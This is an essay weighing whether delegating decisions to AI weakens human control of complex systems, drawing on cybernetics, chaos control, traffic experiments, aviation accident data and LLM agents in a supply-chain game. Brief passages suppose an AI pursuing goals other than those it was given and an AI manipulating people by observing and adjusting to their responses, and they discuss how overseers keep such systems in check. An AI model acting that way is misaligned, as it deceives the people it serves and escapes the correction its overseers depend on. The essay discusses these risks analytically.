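# Does AI make complex systems harder to control? Unpredictability, the illusion of control, and the case for automation

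## The argument that AI weakens control, and where it came from

Companies, armies and public agencies are handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on technology disagree about how this affects human control over the results. Some hold that outcomes become harder to foresee and correct, while the people nominally in charge still believe they have control. Others point to two centuries of machines that ran factories and railways more steadily than people could. Both camps are writing about complex systems, such as stock markets and electricity grids, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour nobody can work out by examining each part alone. Both also draw much of their evidence from automation, which means handing a task or decision from a person to a machine, with or without AI.

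### Carr's essay and Beniger's history

The American writer Nicholas Carr wrote *A Crisis of Control* (2015) after the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He argued that the danger lay in letting computers act alone in a complex world, rather than in a robot uprising. Computers would go on doing what their programmers told them. They were useful as aids because they were mindless and free of fatigue and doubt, but as replacements for people they were dangerous, since a program cannot question its own actions or understand the setting it operates in. His early example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which nearly went bankrupt in 2012 after switching on faulty software. Knight lost only money, but Carr expected the harm from breakdowns and unforeseen effects to grow as software "takes command of more economic, social, military, and personal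 processes".

Carr also objected to secrecy. People depend on algorithms without being able to see how they work or what motivated the people who wrote them, which leaves them open to surveillance and manipulation. He mentions the psychological tests that social networks had secretly run on their members by altering their feeds. This is a different kind of loss from the Knight failure, although Carr groups the two together. At Knight, nobody was in control for most of an hour. When a company secretly steers its users, they lose some control, but the company has a good deal of it.

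Carr took his title from James Beniger, who had used the phrase "crisis of control" for a nineteenth-century problem. In Beniger's account, *The Control Revolution* (1986), control of markets and government rested on personal relationships and face-to-face dealings before industrialisation. Steam power then raised the speed and volume of production and transport beyond what such dealings could manage, and the results included fatal train wrecks and freight cars that went missing for months at a time, according to Monoskop's summary of the book. Shalizi, in a review of the book, writes that machine industry moves goods in flows so large and fast that it does not work unless somebody manages them, which takes a great deal of information.

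In Carr's account, people regained control when information handling caught up, thanks to automated data processing such as the punch-card tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the US census. He sees the present crisis as the mirror image of the old one, because the technology that now outruns people's ability to monitor it is information technology itself.

An opponent of Carr can use this history almost unchanged. Industry had become too fast and intricate for people to supervise, and they regained control largely through more automation. Beniger even states as a rule that a society's ability to maintain control is "directly proportional to the development of its information technologies". If the rule still holds, AI should increase control, so Carr has to explain why the rule no longer holds. He argues that monitoring has fallen behind processing. But monitoring is also information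 processing, and he gives no reason why machines could not help with it, as they did before.

Several details in Beniger make the precedent less reassuring. The tabulator was only one part of the remedy, along with bureaucracy, the telegraph and what he calls rationalization, a habit of simplifying that he defines as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". People had lost control locally, but bureaucracies re-established it with increasing centralisation. Beniger dates the crisis to the middle and late nineteenth century and the fastest part of the response to around the end of the century, so even on the hopeful reading people lived with the problem for decades before mastering it.

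### Feedback, and Wiener's warning

A home heating system illustrates the remaining terms. Somebody who feeds a stove by hand decides when the room needs more heat. A thermostat automates that decision without AI. It compares the measured temperature with the one the householder has set, switches the boiler on or off, and measures again. Adjusting an action according to its measured result is called feedback. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus uses the thermostat as the standard case of negative feedback, where each adjustment pushes the system back towards its set point. The householder has control in the sense used here because she can keep the room within limits she has chosen, despite disturbances such as a cold night.

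Suppose she replaces the thermostat with an AI agent, an AI system that takes several steps to pursue a goal rather than only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. She asks the agent to keep the house comfortable and the bill low. It might change her tariff, warm the house before a price rise, or alter its routine once it has worked out when the family is away. If every house in a city had an agent like this, the city's heating would become a complex system, because each agent would react to prices that all the others were moving. Nobody could tell from one agent's instructions what load the grid would face at six in the evening.

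The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a problem with feedback long before such agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that machines act much faster than people within a limited range. Someone may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can react.

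Wiener's central point is that "human action is a feedback action". To control a machine, a person needs both the power to stop it and the information to know when he should. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about their position. The operator of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener thought learning made this problem worse. The checkers programs of the day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

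In Wiener's best-known example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Six months was ample time to act, so the problem was that the owner had no information about sales, not that the machine was too fast. Wiener's paper therefore contains two mechanisms, one in which the correction comes too slowly and one in which the signal for it never arrives. A remedy for the first, such as a slower machine, would not fix the second. Apart from the checkers programs, he offers illustrations and no data. The subject was pressing when he wrote, however. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

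Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist behind IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two decades later, commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused his followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Samuel's argument has force against the idea that machines might develop a will of their own, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which goes wrong by doing exactly what its owner asked. In the same comments, he also credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, which he counted as a benefit and Wiener saw as a danger.

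### The premises

The argument that AI weakens control draws on all these writers and on some later ones. No one of them states the whole of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. AI is taking over decisions in many linked systems.
2. This makes outcomes harder to predict.
3. What people can predict less, they can control less.
4. People overrate the control they have, and so fail to correct the loss.

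Together, the first three claims imply that control shrinks. The fourth explains why nobody stops this. Without it, the problem might correct itself, because people who noticed they were losing control would take some decisions back from AI.

Carr asserts the first premise more than he argues for it. It finds support in finance, where Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe a rapid adoption of AI that is transforming the industry. In *The Singularity*, published in the same Edge collection as Carr's piece, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) explained why the process might be hard to stop. He dismissed the prospect of robots ruling the world as close to an urban legend, but he worried that people were "on the verge of abdicating control to artificial agents that can't think", by steps that each make good sense locally. People stopped doing large sums by hand, for example, without ever deciding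 to.

The second premise usually rests on the claim that people do not understand the machines. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, point out that programmers know every individual step of an algorithm but cannot follow it through the billions of steps it takes. However, a system can be predictable even if nobody understands it. A bank may not know how its fraud filter reaches a verdict and still know quite precisely how often the filter is wrong. The lack of understanding leads to unpredictability when conditions change and the old error rate no longer applies, or when the filter begins to interact with other programs. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), technology in general, once in use, interacts with its environment in ways that are "impossible to fully predict or control".

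That phrase also shows how the third premise usually enters the argument. Writers put "predict" and "control" side by side as though one implied the other, and they seldom argue for the link, though the heating system suggests that it needs an argument.

The fourth premise comes in more than one version. Psychologists have studied the "illusion of control", the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one actually has. Carr does not use the phrase. Danielsson, an economist, made it the title of a 2022 book about financial regulation, where it means the false sense of security that comes from managing the risks one can measure while other risks build up unseen. That book is not about AI. Herzfeld applies the phrase to predictive algorithms in a review of *In AI We Trust* by Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council.

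Dennett and Wiener warned of a related mistake, overestimating the machine. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, Dennett says the real danger is that people will overestimate how much their tools comprehend and cede authority to them too early. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Someone can make this mistake without any illusion about his own power, as when a passenger trusts the autopilot completely but knows he isn't flying the aeroplane.

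Nowotny's own argument does not fit the four premises well. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, an overview of her book, she argues that people use AI to gain control over the future, come to believe its predictions, and adjust their behaviour until the predictions come true. They lose agency, as Carr would expect, but they lose it because the future has become more predictable, which is the reverse of the second premise. If she is right, people can lose control whether AI makes the future more or less predictable, and an AI system that forecasts human behaviour well does not prove that people are in control.

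### The reply

The case for automation can take the same form:

1. Feedback reduces variation: a machine that measures results and corrects for them keeps a system nearer its target.
2. AI improves forecasts, so people see more of what is coming.
3. Control needs correction and limits more than it needs prediction.

If all this is true, handing decisions to AI need not weaken control and may well strengthen it.

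Beniger's history supports the first of these, as does every working thermostat. Pinker notes that Wiener extended the idea of feedback beyond machinery to society, where laws, customs, media and institutions carry the information a community uses to regulate itself. A defender of automation can argue that AI improves these channels.

Even some of the authors who worry about AI agree, up to a point, that it can improve forecasts. Nowotny expects AI to help people model complex systems and notice when one is nearing a tipping point. Danielsson, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*, grants that AI can find deep patterns in data far more reliably than any human if it has enough observations and a strong signal. He recommends AI for systems "with clearly understood risks", but the events that people most want to control are often the ones with the fewest observations. He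 reports elsewhere that a typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis once in forty-three years, which leaves very little data to train a model on.

The third claim directly contradicts its counterpart in the opposing argument. The householder knows the living room will be at about twenty degrees next Tuesday, even though she can't predict the weather, because the thermostat will correct for it. A cut-off that shuts the boiler down when it overheats works without any prediction of why it overheated. Wiener would accept the example and ask what happens when the boiler can explode before the cut-off responds, or when the thermometer is in the wrong room. He objects to corrections that come too late or lack the right measurement, and a better forecast is only one of several ways to meet that objection.

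Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, made the most general version of the reply in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms* (2015). He agrees with the pessimists that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely, but says the same is true of other large, complex systems. The internal combustion engine brought pollution and a million deaths a year. Traffic lights replaced policemen at junctions and cause some errors that a policeman wouldn't, but the public has decided that the trade is worthwhile. Norvig concludes that control is difficult because the world is complicated, and that adding AI "doesn't fundamentally change things".

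The traffic light is a convenient example because it does the same thing every day. Norvig accepts that programs that learn are different, since they can make new mistakes that are harder to predict and deal with than the repeated mistakes of a fixed program. He trusts designers to cope, much as bridge builders learned to deal with crosswinds. But crosswinds do not change in response to the bridge, whereas learning programs in a market respond to one another. For this sort of reason, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that whether AI raises the risk of a system-wide financial crisis or helps to stabilise the system depends on how severe the shock is, what objectives people have given the AI, and how the participants react to one another.

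## Predictability, stability and control are different properties

The argument that AI weakens control depends on its third premise, that people have less control over what they are less able to predict. This is often true, as when a driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen soon drives off the road. But a system can allow prediction without control, or control without prediction. Stability is different from both, although people tend to assume that a stable system is under someone's control.

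Predictability is how accurately, and how far ahead, a given observer can forecast a given outcome. It depends on both the observer and the outcome. A meteorologist forecasts the weather better than a passer-by, and can forecast July's average temperature more accurately than the temperature on the afternoon of 14 July. Stability is the tendency of a system to return to its normal state after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Control is the ability to bring a system to a chosen state, or keep it within chosen limits, despite disturbances. Unlike stability, control requires someone to choose the state or limits.

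Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse centuries ahead but cannot change when it happens. A thermostat, by contrast, can control a room's temperature without a weather forecast. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby pointed out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that such control is never perfect, because the temperature has to drift slightly before the heater can prevent a larger drift.

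A stock market can be orderly, meaning that people can trade promptly without moving the price much, even though nobody knows what the price will be next month. Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that people value markets for results that nobody could have worked out beforehand, and that "if markets were predictable, we would not need them".

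Stability is also different from control. A broom balanced upright on someone's palm is unstable, but the person balancing it has it under control. The marble is stable, but the slope that returns it to the bottom of the bowl also prevents anyone from leaving it halfway up the side.

### Chaos, and how to control it

Chaotic systems are a hard test for the premise, because nobody can forecast them for long even with full knowledge of their rules. A system is chaotic when small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. One of the simplest examples is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another with no randomness. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022.

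Suppose a forecaster knows the rule exactly but measures the starting number with an error of one millionth. On some steps the error shrinks and on others it grows as much as fourfold, but on average it doubles. To see why, we can write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so after about 20 steps the error fills the whole range and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting number 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

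*You can't predict a game of pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, works out the same effect for a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the next. With this geometry, any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk, and quantum mechanics rules out knowing the starting position more precisely. Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence, meaning an AI with unlimited powers of reasoning, could not predict the game beyond 12 bounces. He argues from this that "if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that performs consistently well.

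The calculation is sound, given its assumptions, but the last step does not follow from it. A method that the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published in 1990 shows why. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), it relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns, or orbits, all of them unstable. The system keeps passing near these orbits and leaving them. A controller picks one, waits until the system comes close, and holds it there with small corrections.

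In the rule above, the simplest repeating pattern is the number 0.75, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. This pattern is unstable. From 0.755 the rule gives about 0.740, then about 0.770, and the numbers keep moving away from 0.75. Suppose a controller can adjust the multiplier, which is normally 4. When the number is 0.755, she raises the multiplier to about 4.055 for one step, and the next number is almost exactly 0.75. If she can change the multiplier by no more than 0.1 either way, she has to wait until the number comes within about 0.009 of 0.75, which happens on average about once in seventy steps. After that she measures and corrects at every step.

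Her instruments are no better than the forecaster's, but her error of one millionth grows only to about two millionths before she measures again, so it never grows for the twenty steps it would take to fill the range. She could go a dozen steps without measuring, but after twenty the error would be too large for her dial to correct. As long as she keeps correcting, anyone can forecast that the number will be close to 0.75 at step 1,000. She has made the system predictable by controlling it, whereas the third premise assumes that prediction comes before control.

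The method also works outside arithmetic. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* lists successful experiments on a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies it to keeping a spacecraft near a point where the pulls of the Earth and Moon balance its motion. *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* (2015) points out that the controller needs only some information about how the system behaves around the chosen orbit, not a detailed model of the whole system. Chaos also allows smaller corrections, because a small push soon has a large effect, while the same push would barely shift a system with a stable orbit.

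The method has limits, however. In *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017), which applied it to a close relative of the rule above with the multiplier at 3.9, the chosen orbit took some time to settle. According to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, noise can cause occasional bursts in which the system strays far from the orbit. Small corrections also work only for patterns the system already contains. To hold the number at 0.6 instead of 0.75, the controller would have to turn her dial all the way down to 2.5. The experiments also used lasers and circuits, which, unlike traders or armies, obey fixed laws and do not try to outguess the person controlling them.

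Pinball counts against Heninger's last step, as he partly concedes. He notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He takes this as evidence that skill has a limit. A long comment under the essay argues instead that players can control the game without being able to predict how the ball would move without their intervention. This seems the better reading, since the players do score consistently. The commenter adds that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would dissipate in milliseconds if left alone, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply, objects that Heninger's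 reasoning would also rule out successful human planning.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that weather simulations become less accurate than a guess from historical averages after about ten days, but that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable. With the rule above, nobody can predict the number at step 50, but over a long run the number will be below 0.1 on about one step in five. In messier systems, the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably.

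Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could protect people from an AI that tried to manipulate them, because it could not predict their responses. How much of human behaviour is chaotic is unknown, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) acknowledges that some of it is predictable long in advance. Even if much of it is chaotic, the protection would be strong only against an AI that had one chance to influence somebody. An AI that talks to a person every day can observe each response and adjust, like the controller with her dial. A commenter on the essay concludes that if the influence needs constant renewal, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to escape it.

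### How many responses control requires

The controller with the dial had one kind of error to correct. Ashby asked what happens when many different things can go wrong. He imagined a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response available to the regulator, and the outcome in each cell. The regulator detects the disturbance and picks a response. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance.

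In a table with 64 disturbances as rows and 8 responses as columns, each outcome can appear at most once per column, and so in at most 8 rows. Even the best choice of responses therefore leaves at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes. In bits, where each bit stands for a doubling of the possibilities, the disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 3, which leaves at least 3 bits in the outcomes. Sixteen responses would cut the minimum to four outcomes, and keeping the outcome constant would require 64 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety".

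Critics disagree about the law's value. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it "a limited tautology" that may lead designers to miss other ways of controlling a system. An online notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". Ashby wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, so the charge of tautology would not have troubled him much. The practical question is whether a real system meets the condition about repeated outcomes.

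Many controllers do not need a separate response for every disturbance. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The environment itself partly reduces the variety of outcomes, which Ashby allowed for in an extended version of the law. If, under any given response, each outcome results from four different disturbances, 8 responses to 64 disturbances may leave as few as two outcomes. Thick walls have this effect on a house, because they turn many different nights into roughly the same indoor temperature. A stable system thus needs fewer responses from whoever controls it.

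Ashby's table also applies to a human supervising an AI system, though he was not writing about AI. If the system can go wrong in 64 ways that each need a different remedy, and the supervisor has only eight remedies, she cannot prevent all the bad outcomes, however clever or attentive she is. The law does not apply to an off switch, even though it gives her only two options, because "off" produces the same outcome whatever has gone wrong. She can rely on the switch if the system is safe when stopped and she can do without its work. A program that issues refunds meets both conditions, but software that balances an electricity grid may not, because what happens after a shutdown depends on the state of the grid at that moment.

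The supervisor must also know which remedy to use. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. His ten signallers can together report 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he would need to counter every move. People who check a sample of an AI system's decisions face a similar limit, and hiring more of them raises it only in proportion to their number.

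The same law implies that AI can help an overseer keep control. Ashby considered a controller who only sets the target and leaves the responses to a regulator. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbance herself, because the regulator supplies the variety of responses that the law requires. An AI system that can recognise 64 faults and apply 64 remedies could therefore give one person control that she could never exercise by hand.

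That result assumes that the regulator works and pursues the target she set. If it might not, the AI system's own faults become further disturbances, and she needs an independent way to notice and correct them. Danzig similarly distinguishes users from overseers. A driver doesn't need to know how a gearbox works, but whoever is responsible for the risks of a whole system has to understand its complexity, and for that person "distrust is an imperative". He recommends treating learning machines like junior officials, whose superiors keep reviewing their work and expand or withdraw their powers based on their record, rather than certifying the machines once.

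### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Someone who delegates a task to a system may be able to rely on it without foreseeing its individual actions, if she can predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a chess game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to guess Kasparov's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city can predict that they will get there without being able to predict a single turn.

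This is an exception to the second premise, that AI makes outcomes harder to predict. If a competent AI system takes over a task, the steps may become harder to predict while the result becomes easier to predict. An observer can't infer the likely result just from the fact that the moves are surprising. A novice would also be unsure of every move by an opponent who played at random, but would expect to win.

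The prediction depends on knowing the goal. In chess the rules define it, and the airport passenger has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight. People know what they asked an AI system to do, but the system may pursue something else, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory found out. The prediction also depends on there being no equally skilled opponent. If Kasparov plays someone of his own strength, his skill is no longer enough to predict who will win. Likewise, if two equally capable AI systems worked against each other in a market or a war, the outcome would be as hard to predict as their moves.

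Another advantage of chess is that the program can only make moves on the board. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do within the game, but knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. An AI agent that can send messages and spend money has no such limit unless somebody builds one.

Even a reliable prediction does not give control. The novice who faces Kasparov can predict his own defeat with near certainty but cannot prevent it, like the astronomer watching the eclipse. The airport passenger does better only because his friend shares his goal. If the friend wanted to go somewhere else, the passenger's confidence in the friend's driving would not get him to the airport.

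### What survives of the third premise

The third premise is false as a general rule. A person can lose the ability to forecast a system far ahead and still control it, and even a perfect forecast may give them no control. But the thermostat and the controller with the dial both depend on some prediction. Whoever installed the thermostat had to know that switching the heater on makes the room warmer. The controller had to know what turning the dial would do to the next number. If the dial had worked backwards on some steps without warning, her corrections would have driven the number away from the target.

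Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, used an economic model of a decision-maker adjusting to a changing environment to study the value of short-range and long-range forecasts. They argue that people who lament the lack of long-range forecasts often confuse long-run uncertainty with a need for long-run predictability. If the decision-maker can change course, short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, and in the model they can matter more, even though each change has a cost. In its summary, the American Economic Association contrasts this with farmers who choose a crop at the start of the season. They cannot switch if the weather turns bad two months later, so they need a reliable forecast for the whole season.

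Heninger's argument holds in the farmer's case. Someone who launches a pinball and then takes his hands off the machine needs to predict every bounce. The same is true of any irreversible decision, and an AI system that makes one badly may leave nothing to correct. When people can revise a decision, they need to forecast only as far as their next chance to revise it.

The version of the premise that survives is too narrow to support Carr's argument. Control requires predicting the short-term effects of one's own corrections, having time to make them before the error grows too large for them to fix, and having enough different corrections for the different things that can go wrong. AI could therefore make the distant future harder to foresee without weakening control. To weaken control, it would have to make the effects of corrections less predictable, for instance because other agents react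 to them, or shorten the time people have to make them.

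## How automatic feedback steadies a system, and when it does not

The case for automation begins with negative feedback, such as a thermostat provides. How well the feedback works depends on how strongly the machine corrects and how old its information is.

Take an automatic shower valve that reads the water temperature every ten seconds and then adjusts the mix. Let e(n) be the error at the nth reading, in degrees below the target, and let k be the share of the measured error that the valve tries to remove each time. If the valve acts on a fresh reading, then

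e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n).

With k = 0.5, water that starts 10 degrees too cold is 5 degrees too cold at the next reading, then 2.5, then 1.25. With k = 1, the valve removes the whole error in one step. With k between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. The errors grow only when k is above 2.

Now put a length of pipe between the valve and the sensor, so that the valve always acts on the previous reading:

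e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n−1).

With k = 1, the error now runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The valve that fixed the temperature in one step now alternately chills and scalds the bather. With k = 0.5, the error runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0, and the water soon settles. The delay has lowered the limit on k from 2 to 1, and a delay of two readings would lower it to about 0.62. A machine acting on old information can therefore still steady a system if it corrects gently, but forceful corrections enlarge the disturbances it should remove.

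### Cars in a line

A machine can also keep itself steady while unsettling the machines around it. Suppose the first car in a line slows by 10 km/h. If each car behind it passes on 95% of the speed change ahead, the 20th car behind it slows by only 3.6 km/h (10 multiplied by 0.95 twenty times). If each passes on 105%, that car slows by more than 26 km/h. A passenger in one of the cars would hardly notice the difference between the two rules. Traffic engineers call the first line string stable and the second string unstable. In a string-unstable line, a tap on the brakes can grow into a jam with no visible cause.

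Human drivers produce such jams even without automation. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, closing any gap that opened ahead. A stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds. One car could control its own speed while a person steered, and the researchers switched on its controller at 126 seconds. The controller held a steady speed whenever it was safe. The controlled car let a gap open when the car in front sped up and used up the gap when that car braked, so it did not pass the wave on.

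The controlled car made up less than a twentieth of the traffic but steadied all the rest. It worked best at a set speed of 27 km/h. Compared with when the wave ran freely, the spread of speeds around the average fell by 81% and fuel use by 42.5%. Hard braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12, and 14% more cars passed a given point each hour. But when the researchers raised the set speed by less than 2 km/h, the car travelled faster than the traffic around it and had to brake, and the wave came back. It faded when they lowered the speed again and returned when they switched the controller off.

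A person had chosen that set speed by watching the traffic. In a second run, a trained driver followed the same strategy by hand, at a speed an observer read out to him, and the spread of speeds fell by about half. In a third, the controller calculated the average speed itself. The spread fell by 55%, only slightly more than with the human driver, and traffic flow dropped a little. These were single runs, so small differences between them mean little. But the results suggest that much of the benefit came from holding a steady speed, which a person can also do. The controller does it more precisely, without a driver's urge to close the gap.

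Because a circular track has no junctions or lane changes, several of the same researchers later tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 automated vehicles. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report that a single controlled vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. This is better evidence than the track for what would happen on a real road, although the researchers could not rerun the same morning's traffic without the vehicle for comparison.

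Researchers designed all these controllers to smooth traffic, unlike the adaptive cruise controls that people can buy, which brake and accelerate automatically to keep a set distance from the car in front. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a mathematical model to each and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances. The fitted delays in sensing the car ahead ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

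They then checked the result on the road with seven identical cars following a leader. The leader slowed by 6 mph, from 50 to 44. Each car behind braked harder than the one in front of it, until the last had slowed by 25 mph. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per car, far more than the 5% in the example above. The last car fell below its cruise control's minimum speed, so the system handed control back to the driver. The simulation had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph, so the fitted model had underestimated the problem.

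None of these cars had malfunctioned. Each kept its distance from the car ahead, as its buyer wanted, and its program took no account of the cars behind. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way, and they caution that the cruise controls might still amplify disturbances less than people do. An earlier study of one electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that even a string-unstable system can damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length. Automatic feedback can therefore calm traffic or make it worse, depending on what it was designed to do and how late its measurements arrive.

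### Four generations of jets

Commercial aviation has a longer record than traffic control, and its data cover deaths rather than oscillations. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations, each with more automation than the last.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
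|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems, dials and gauges | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. With envelope protection, the computers also keep the aircraft within limits of speed, angle and load, whatever the pilot commands. This is automatic control of a dangerous machine, though not AI in the modern sense. Generation 4 jets, which have both features, made about 21 million flights in 2025.

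Automation accounts for only part of the drop from 2.45 to 0.04, because the averages come from different decades. Airbus itself gives much of the credit to regulation, better training and a stronger safety culture. In the 1970s the industry recognised that crews' mistakes caused many accidents, and in the 1980s it adopted crew resource management, which trains cockpit crews to share information and question one another. Later the industry made airlines manage risks systematically instead of waiting for accidents.

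Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes some of these differences. The newer jets had between a quarter and a third of the older jets' fatal accident rate, under broadly the same rules. But airlines that can afford new aircraft may also train their crews better. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as generation 3, which raises the older generation's rate by including the two crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

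The types of accident that declined are stronger evidence. Generation 3 introduced terrain warnings and better navigation displays, and fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from generation 2. Generation 4 added envelope protection, and fatal accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91% from generation 3, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*. A general improvement in training would not have produced declines that so closely match what each new device was meant to prevent. However, these figures compare whole service lives, so some of the decline is due to newer generations having flown in later decades.

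The statistics leave out the crash of a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, shortly after take-off in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. The crash killed 260 people. Including it would change a ten-year average over so many flights very little, but a single crash can greatly affect one year's death toll. The International Air Transport Association, which does include the crash, counted 394 deaths in 2025, up from 244 the year before, even though accidents fell from 54 to 51, as newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports.

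The evidence from aviation therefore supports the case for automation, even after allowing for the practice pilots lose when computers do the flying. The support is stronger for automation that does not take over the whole flight. A terrain warning gives the crew information earlier and leaves the decision to them, while envelope protection sets limits and lets the pilot fly freely within them.

### AI agents in the beer game

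The machines so far followed fixed rules. Researchers have used the beer game to study what happens when LLM agents take over a chain of linked decisions. MIT invented the game in the 1960s, according to *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025). Four players each run one firm in a supply chain that goes from factory to distributor to wholesaler to retailer. Each week they decide only how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Holding stock and leaving orders unfilled both cost money. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

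Human teams usually do badly. A small rise in demand leaves the retailer short, so he orders extra. The beer does not arrive at once, so he orders again, forgetting what is already on its way. The wholesaler sees a surge in orders and overreacts too, and by the time orders reach the factory, the swings are huge. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. It combines the two faults described above. Each player corrects on old information, like the shower valve, and amplifies the disturbance for the next, like a car in a string-unstable line.

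In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), LLM agents reproduced the bullwhip effect and the short-sighted ordering behind it, but they made steadier decisions than people. LLM traders have also steadied prices in some simulated markets.

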